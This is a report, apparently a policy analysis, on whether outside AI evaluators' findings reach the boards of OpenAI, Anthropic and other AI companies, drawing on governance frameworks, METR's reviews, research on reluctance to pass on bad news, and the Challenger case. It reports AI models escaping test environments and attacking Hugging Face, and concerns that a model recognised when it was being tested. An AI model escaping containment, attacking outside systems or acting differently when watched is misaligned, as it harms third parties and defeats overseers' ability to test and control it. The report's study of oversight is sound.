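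The three denied misconduct in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that internal policies for the unprecedented investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. They said he had done so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They wrote that Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

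Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons and the three have an obvious interest in defending their own version. The dismissals don't prove that OpenAI wanted to suppress any of METR's findings. A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, and a contact who shares too much with an evaluator can do real harm.

No one disputes that METR's technical contact for a very sensitive investigation was an employee whom management could dismiss. If Korbak's account is accurate, he was also relying on customs that OpenAI had not fully written down. The letter said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Staff who are afraid may well tell evaluators less and may be slower to press an evaluator's unwelcome finding on their own executives. An evaluator most needs a written right to approach a director when its usual contact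 has just lost his job or fears losing it.

Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's right to publish the Frontier Risk Report without approval is a partial exception, but the companies still controlled the release of non-public facts.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. The first fear proved wrong when OpenAI signed up METR again in November. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements included some, such as approved contacts and formal confirmation of what staff say, but critics complained that these rules were too strict.

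## How OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies route findings to their boards

Once a company receives an evaluator's finding, its own safety rules largely determine who reads it next. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules. At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision about a model, usually with advice from safety staff, and directors can review that decision. Neither company promises in its rules that a director will get the evaluator's own report, although OpenAI has separately agreed to this for its pilot with Transluce.

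### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include tests by outsiders. Staff write a separate Safeguards Report on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI may also have outsiders attack the safeguards. The group can also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

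All the outside work is optional. OpenAI promises third-party evaluation only if it decides a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". If the group asks for expert opinions, the analysis it receives includes them. Otherwise its members may learn of an outside finding only from a staff summary.

If an outside tester gets past a model's safeguards and obtains usable instructions for making a known pathogen, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could still judge the safeguards sufficient and recommend release. It could also ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk.

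The group can't delay a launch by refusing to make a recommendation, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, and members need its approval to stay beyond their one-year terms. The chair makes the final decisions within the group. A member who kept siding with outside evaluators against launches might not be kept on. But OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning, so a director who asked should find a written record.

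### What reaches the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board committee and named four members: Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie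 Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee reviewed o1's safety evaluation results when it considered whether the model was fit to launch. So directors do see test results, but in this arrangement management briefs them. A director could demand an evaluator's full report, but would first have to suspect that the briefing was incomplete.

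The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured 20 concessions in exchange for letting it go ahead, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by critics of the restructuring. Several of these concern the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the corporation develops and releases models.
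- It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release.
- It has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe meetings of the corporation's board.

The corporation's own directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

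The committee has used its powers. Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays are good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, but he did not give enough detail to tell whether an outside evaluator's finding prompted any of them.

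The limits of the committee's authority are unclear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If an evaluator concluded that OpenAI was monitoring its internal models badly, the committee could presumably order a fix under its general power to reduce risks. It is less clear whether management would need the committee's approval to keep using those models.

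OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring. As of September 2026, the company had not updated it to reflect the two boards or the committee's power to stop a release, though it promised in August to revise it.

### A second OpenAI framework and a second board

In May 2026 OpenAI added another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It describes outside input in weaker terms, stating that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts, including independent evaluators. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases.

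The newer document also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable models in the EU. This board oversees the models' risks for EU purposes, and material changes to the framework go to it as well as to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI makes no similar promise about findings, so the Irish board may not learn that a model has failed an outside test.

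OpenAI also has a plan for responding to safety incidents, including ones that outsiders discover. Under the plan, staff assess how serious an incident is, notify the "appropriate internal teams" and escalate it "as appropriate". That wording leaves staff to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report to directors.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can depend on that judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The company realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

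OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures to contain the models. The first warnings came from OpenAI's own staff and systems. An outside evaluator's warning could stop at the same point if the employees who received it thought no action was required.

### Anthropic's route through two executives

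The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, collect criticism from colleagues and "usually" ask trusted outsiders for feedback too.

The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing the models. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

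That last list omits the outsiders' feedback, although the two executives receive it one step earlier. If the executives followed the rule literally, directors would get the employees' criticism of the report but not the outsiders'. The omission may just be loose drafting, and nothing in the policy stops the executives from passing the feedback on.

Directors also normally hear about the decision after the executives have made it. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the decision relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Requiring their approval here is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive.

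A finding about a single model just before its launch may not fit this procedure, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions about releasing models. The Trust gets regular briefings that cover test results and safeguards, but Anthropic's policy doesn't promise these to the board. Anthropic may well brief its directors before big launches anyway.

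Anthropic's employees have another route to the board, which external evaluators cannot use. They can report possible violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and hears promptly about any that Anthropic substantiates and that involve a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the people who can receive it must include at least one director. An employee who thought executives had broken the policy in handling an evaluator's finding could use this channel.

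Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find out whether directors received the required documents, but does not judge whether the decisions were good.

### When Anthropic must commission an external review

Besides informal feedback, the policy provides for a full external review, in which an outside organisation reads a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publishes its assessment. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, identifies claims it disputes, and considers how Anthropic could reduce the risks. It also judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The reviewer must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated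 it.

Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The dispute over whether the company has crossed that threshold therefore affects whether it must commission a review. METR's view would not make a review compulsory, even if METR were certain that the company had crossed the threshold.

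The Trust can request a public or private review of the whole report or particular sections at any time. It must also approve the reviewer, while the board is only consulted. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

The Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed part of the report, but a review requested by the Trust would have let people outside management choose the questions. The trustees might have asked about biological weapons. Anthropic had recently changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's account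 of the August report, Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

Under the policy, the board must approve changes like that one in consultation with the Trust. A director voting on a new threshold would have good reason to ask what outside testers had found and how many models that met the old threshold would not meet the new one.

The timing of external reviews also makes them less useful to directors. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The directors could discuss the report weeks before the reviewer has finished. Anthropic says it will work toward having the review completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

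### METR's review of the February 2026 report

In 2025, METR had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the core report team largely agreed with METR and with an internal review but did not endorse every concern. The team thought more time might have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

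In a second review, of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic again revised its report during the review, and METR reviewed both the 11 February version and the 3 March revision.

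The review METR published in May 2026 is the best case for tracing a finding through Anthropic, because METR recorded the dates. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

Most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the section relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, although a 45% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

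Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one answer was missing. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, although it found no sign of strong pressure on them in the summaries it saw.

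METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the model could not fully automate AI research, and a better survey would not have resolved this objection. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because the model had by then been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A director deciding how far to trust the next report would want to know that METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

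The review that produced the finding took 52 days, compared with the 30 that the policy now allows a reviewer. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with more of the evidence, which the team could discuss with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two finished versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and the other taking account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

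Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR accepted this veto power because the two were still piloting the process, but it wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

In the second version, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to describe the missing survey answer correctly. It kept its larger objections about the coarse answer options and the small sample of 16 respondents, which a corrected description would not fix. METR suggested more neutral wording, more participants and an option for a chance below 1%, but these changes could improve only a later survey.

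It is less clear whether any director saw the finding before the public did. METR's account of the process describes dealings with Anthropic staff but doesn't mention the board or the Trust. Staff had the list of disagreements by 25 March, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have seen it soon after, but METR doesn't say so. Any director could have read the review once METR published it, about three months after the report it criticised.

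Two days after METR delivered its final versions, Anthropic (2026) changed its policy to let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic did not link the change to METR's review, and the timing may be a coincidence. If the review prompted the change, this would be its most important result, because it gave a body outside management the power to request the next review.

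### Whether OpenAI's directors could act

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release and has already delayed some. The main doubts are whether it is independent and whether it can judge a technical dispute.

As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. A director who had supported a launch at the corporation might therefore have to reconsider that decision for the nonprofit. The law reduces the conflict somewhat by requiring these directors to put the mission first on both boards when they consider safety and security questions. Even with that duty, people rarely enjoy finding fault with their own decisions.

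OpenAI had agreed to add at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. When Not For Private Gain reported in September, the company had not named one, but it had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a big enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. A delayed model could affect their businesses, though this doesn't make them unfit to judge a safety finding.

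The overlap has the advantage that a director who sits on both boards already knows about the company's plans, even if the nonprofit isn't told separately. If such a director learns of a serious finding at a meeting of the corporation's board, at least one member of the nonprofit's board knows about it.

Staffing may be the more serious weakness. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Kolter, a machine learning expert, could read an evaluator's report critically, but he is one person, and the company releases models often. Without staff of their own, the other members would probably have to ask the corporation's employees whether criticism of those employees was fair.

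Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation, testified in the Musk trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to halt the corporation's releases. He was answering a question about safety research, however, so it may not reflect his full view of the nonprofit's role.

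### Whether Anthropic's directors could act

Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" on most Risk Reports. The board still has its ordinary authority over the executives, so it could order a delay or replace the chief executive, though the policy mentions neither step. The Trust can refuse to approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but otherwise the policy gives it no vote on whether a model goes ahead.

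The Trust's greater power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the voting arrangements in Anthropic's October filing to go public. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold that share through a company they own.

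The founders' share would matter little in a dispute over a particular finding, because shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. If the executives don't decide, the directors do, and the Trust chose most of the directors. A board majority that believed an evaluator over Amodei could therefore act without a shareholder vote.

In practice the decision would be hard, because the directors would be opposing a founder whose group controls most other shareholder votes, probably over a technical argument that he and his safety staff had rejected. The Trust's right to elect the majority of directors has no end date, but it can be amended, so the directors' independence also depends on keeping that right in place.

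### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Google and Meta each received a private report from METR as part of the Frontier Risk Report. If a finding from such a report reached their boards, the directors' ability to act on it would depend heavily on who controls the shares.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. He could therefore vote out a director who wanted to stop a model on an evaluator's advice. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

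Google's board is that of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes but do not run the company. A finding that reached the board would therefore also reach them, and they could back the directors against the chief executive. Nvidia, which mainly sells AI chips but also trains models, has no controlling shareholder. Its directors would have the usual freedom to overrule a chief executive, but few boards would lightly overrule one who, like Jensen Huang, co-founded the company and has led it ever since.

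## How management can soften or hold back findings before directors see them

Directors who can stop a release also need to know when there is a reason to stop it. Management can make a finding sound much less serious in its papers for the board, even without lying.

### Six ways to weaken a finding

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model's safeguards and sends the company this fictional finding:

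> Our testers got past the safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts and obtained usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. We had only five days, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. We rate the problem severe and advise against release until the company has fixed it.

| Change | Evaluator's words | Board paper |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Our testers got past the safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts" | "Outside experts tested the model before launch." |
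| Delay | "We ... advise against release" | The same words, in the papers for a meeting two weeks after the launch |
| Averaging | "9 of 40 attempts" | "The safeguards held in 98% of attempts across 12 areas." |
| Lost caveat | "We had only five days, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often." | "Testers got past the safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts." |
| Lower severity | "We rate the problem severe" | "Testers found a moderate weakness, which staff are addressing." |
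| Rebuttal only | "We ... advise against release" | "One evaluator suggested a delay. Management considers its test unrealistic." |

The 98% comes from combining the virus tests with 11 other areas, each with 40 attempts and no failures. The safeguards held in 471 of 480 attempts overall, but directors can't tell from that total that they failed more than a fifth of the time in one area. Directors told only that "outside experts tested the model" might ask what the experts found, but they are unlikely to question the 98% because it seems to answer that already.

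Even a complete paper can be of little use if it reaches directors late. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Delay can happen without bad intentions. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, two executives normally decide on a Risk Report before the board receives it.

Management may be right to lower a severity rating, for instance if engineers have since fixed the flaw, but directors should know that management changed it. Management may also be right that a test was unrealistic, but directors who read only that rebuttal won't see the evaluator's answer, which might be a good one. For example, the evaluator might point out that the testers who succeeded had never studied biology.

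### An illustrative model of the hand-offs

Assume that the warning about the five days has to survive four hand-offs: from the evaluator to its contact at the company, then to the safety group, the chief executive and finally the board committee. If each hand-off keeps the warning with probability 0.8, the committee sees it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any AI company. But they show how a chain of fairly reliable people can lose a caveat more than half the time.

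Now suppose the evaluator also sends the committee a separate copy, which has a 0.9 probability of getting the warning through. If the two routes fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.59 × 0.1, or about 0.06, so the warning arrives with probability of about 0.94. Without the extra copy, the warning would have to survive each of the four hand-offs about 98.5% of the time to be as likely to arrive.

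The routes may not fail independently, because the same evaluator writes both versions and the same directors read them. Correlation alone would do little harm in this example, since the overall probability can't fall below the separate copy's 0.9. The bigger danger is that a shared cause makes the 0.9 estimate too high. For example, an evaluator hoping for more work from the company might tone down its report before sending it to anyone. If it dropped the warning in 30% of cases, the overall probability would fall to 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.66. The chief executive could also tell the committee beforehand that the evaluator was inexperienced, and the directors might then discount both versions.

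In the model, every lost caveat is an accident. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) offers a more realistic one, which separates a project manager's honest errors from the tendency to make a project look better than the manager believes it is. Together, these can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the slant. In a long reporting chain, honest errors can partly cancel out, but a finding becomes steadily milder when several people slant it in the same direction.

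### Experiments on passing on bad news

Psychologists have studied people's reluctance to pass on bad news since 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Behaviour Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a post on a University of Warwick course blog, describes their experiment. Participants who thought they were in a study of consumer preferences overheard that a man named Glen Lester should call home at once. Some heard that there was good news for him, and others heard that there was very bad news. When Glen arrived, more participants gave him the full message if the news was good. Some mentioned the call but at first didn't say whether the news was good or bad.

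According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, including any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Employees with a launch date to meet have stronger reasons to keep quiet than the messengers in the experiment did.

Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, measured how long people delay giving bad news. In an experiment with 165 participants, people had to tell a friend or a stranger the result of a fake test, and they waited longer before giving a low score. Videos of the conversations showed that they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Executives who examine an evaluator's method only after a bad result would be making the same mistake. In another experiment, with 114 participants, delay and reluctance both increased as the score went from high to medium to low.

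Directors may not get bad news even if they ask for it. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to tell was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. The students worried more about upsetting the friend than about taking the blame. But they were imagining a favour to a friend, and an employee whose job is to report test results may feel more obliged to speak.

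*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more cards with good news than bad news, but only when the message was important, and the pattern did not appear in Madrid. If the same holds inside companies, people are most reluctant to pass on the findings that a board most needs to see.

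Messengers also have some reason to fear being disliked for bringing bad news. In a study described by the British Psychological Society, people imagined getting a skin biopsy result. When the result was bad, they rated the nurse who told them as less likeable, but not a second nurse who only scheduled the next appointment.

Research on software projects comes closer to what happens in an AI company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* warns that employees often put a positive spin on what they tell senior managers, and that executives often ignore the bad news they do get. An extract on the blog Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014) describes a study of 56 experienced project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that over 40% of the reports made projects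 look better than they were.

Outside scrutiny can make staff more defensive in what they report. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, found that some project teams thought their auditors were unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and scrutinised the teams more closely, which made them more defensive still. An AI company's staff could react to an evaluator the same way, especially if the evaluator criticises the staff's own tests.

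### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. NASA's launch reviews had four levels, from the contractors at Level IV up to a senior headquarters official at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident established how a warning from the lowest level never reached the top two.

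On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. A NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers conferred for about thirty minutes while two engineers kept objecting. One of them testified that a senior executive then asked the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then reversed its advice and recommended launching.

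The head of engineering later said that his company normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it had felt obliged to prove that they would fail. His engineers could not prove that, and had no figures for how much the cold would increase the risk. An AI evaluator is in a similar position if executives will delay a model only after someone proves it is dangerous.

Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager at Level III, phoned the Level II programme manager at about 11:30 that night and said that bad weather at sea might hamper the recovery of the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Early the next morning, Mulloy and his boss told the director of their space centre that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it, but left out the engineers' dissent. The director testified that he would have objected to the launch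 if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the people who approved it had known all the facts.

Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the problem broke no launch rule, that managers at his level had settled it, and that they settled many problems without telling the programme manager. Large organisations do have to let lower-level managers settle many problems, but Mulloy had argued against the engineers, so he was badly placed to judge whether this one was settled.

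NASA's separate routes for news about the O-rings also failed to give the top levels an independent view, because they either bypassed those levels or carried the same watered-down account. A joint task force was testing the seals, but it did not report to Level II. Each launch review was supposed to consider problems from earlier flights, but nobody mentioned the O-rings in the review for this launch. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction on the seals for six flights in a row without the top two levels knowing. The Presidential Commission found that, as the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA played them down in briefings and reports to management.

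This case involved managers and engineers but no company directors, and the warning came from the part's manufacturer rather than an outside evaluator. The case is therefore better evidence about long chains of command than about boards.

### What OpenAI's directors and executives heard

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. He soon returned to the job. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss him, alleged on a podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning the board (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

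The silence about ChatGPT may have an innocent explanation, since the model behind it had been available to developers for months and OpenAI saw the launch as a low-key research preview. The allegation about safety processes is more serious, because directors who don't know which checks a company performs can't ask for the results. OpenAI rejected Toner's account and pointed to a later review, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. That review, by the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that worries about product safety or security had not caused Altman's dismissal. It leaves open whether he described the safety processes accurately. Toner's allegations concern internal information, not an outside evaluator's findings.

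In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing (the article's opening appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). They sent the emails months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. It is unclear whether any director saw the emails.

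The same article described findings from outsiders. These were security researchers who had looked for flaws on their own initiative, not evaluators under contract. A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), gives two examples:

- In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, one that could have exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, disparaged their efforts in a shared Slack channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.
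- In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

Wardle's finding got through because he had friends at the company he could call. An evaluator without such contacts would have had only the official channel, where Wardle's report had stalled.

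OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety practices faster and said it had slowed some development. OpenAI also announced that week that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, so warnings can change its decisions, at least after a public crisis.

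Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before ChatGPT came out, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI responded that it protects its sensitive systems, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

Employees may also fear for their jobs. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed, warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, Forlini reported. OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

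### When filtering helps directors

Directors can't read everything, and most are not AI researchers. A director would have gained little from reading each of the UK institute's vulnerability reports while OpenAI's engineers were already fixing the flaws. Bugs in the tests can also make early results wrong. A company could even hide a serious finding in hundreds of pages sent to the board.

Someone therefore has to select and explain the findings, and management often understands the model best. A summary becomes suppression when it leaves out material that could have changed the directors' decision. Directors don't need the wording of all 40 attempts to get past the safeguards, but they do need to know before the launch that the evaluator advised against release.

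A fair board paper on the fictional finding could still be short:

> The evaluator got past the virus safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts. It rates the problem severe and advises against release. It had five days for testing and expects a determined attacker to do better. Management rates the problem moderate because it believes few attackers have the testers' skills. The evaluator disagrees, and its reply and full report are attached.

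This version is much shorter than a full report and gives management's view, but a director can see that there is a dispute and find out more. It would become suppression if management removed the evaluator's advice or refused a director's request for the full report.

The person writing the summary may slant it without noticing, even when they mean to be accurate. In an experiment reported by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people choosing information to give others about themselves favoured flattering items. When the researchers encouraged them to be accurate, they chose flattering and unflattering items about equally, but never more unflattering ones, even when those were accurate. Telling staff to be accurate might therefore make board papers fairer, but still not as negative as a very bad finding requires. Letting the evaluator check the summary before it goes to directors would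 catch some of the remaining slant, if the evaluator felt free to object.

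## How legal privilege and confidentiality restrict what is written and who reads it

A company's lawyers can also affect what directors read, because anything an evaluator writes could become evidence against the company. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Legal privilege lets a company withhold some of these documents. To claim privilege for an evaluator's findings, the company has to organise the work around its lawyers, which may mean that fewer people see the findings and less is written down.

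### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. If a chief executive asks the company's lawyer whether releasing a model could get the company sued, an opponent in the lawsuit can't obtain the question or the answer, even if they would be useful evidence. The privilege can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains the client's tax records.

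Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because opponents can still get a document by showing that they have a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask an employee under oath whether a model escaped from a test environment, even if the only written account of the escape is privileged.

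A confidentiality clause in a testing contract can stop an evaluator from publishing a report, but unlike legal privilege, it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand the report over. The court may limit who else can read it.

### Hiring an evaluator through a law firm

Companies that suffer a data breach often hire investigators through an outside law firm. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that almost every lawyer interviewed routinely recommended a contract between the company, the law firm and the investigators. The investigators work under the law firm's direction and deliver their report to the lawyers, who control who at the company reads it. The privilege belongs to the company, so the company can give it up but the investigators can't.

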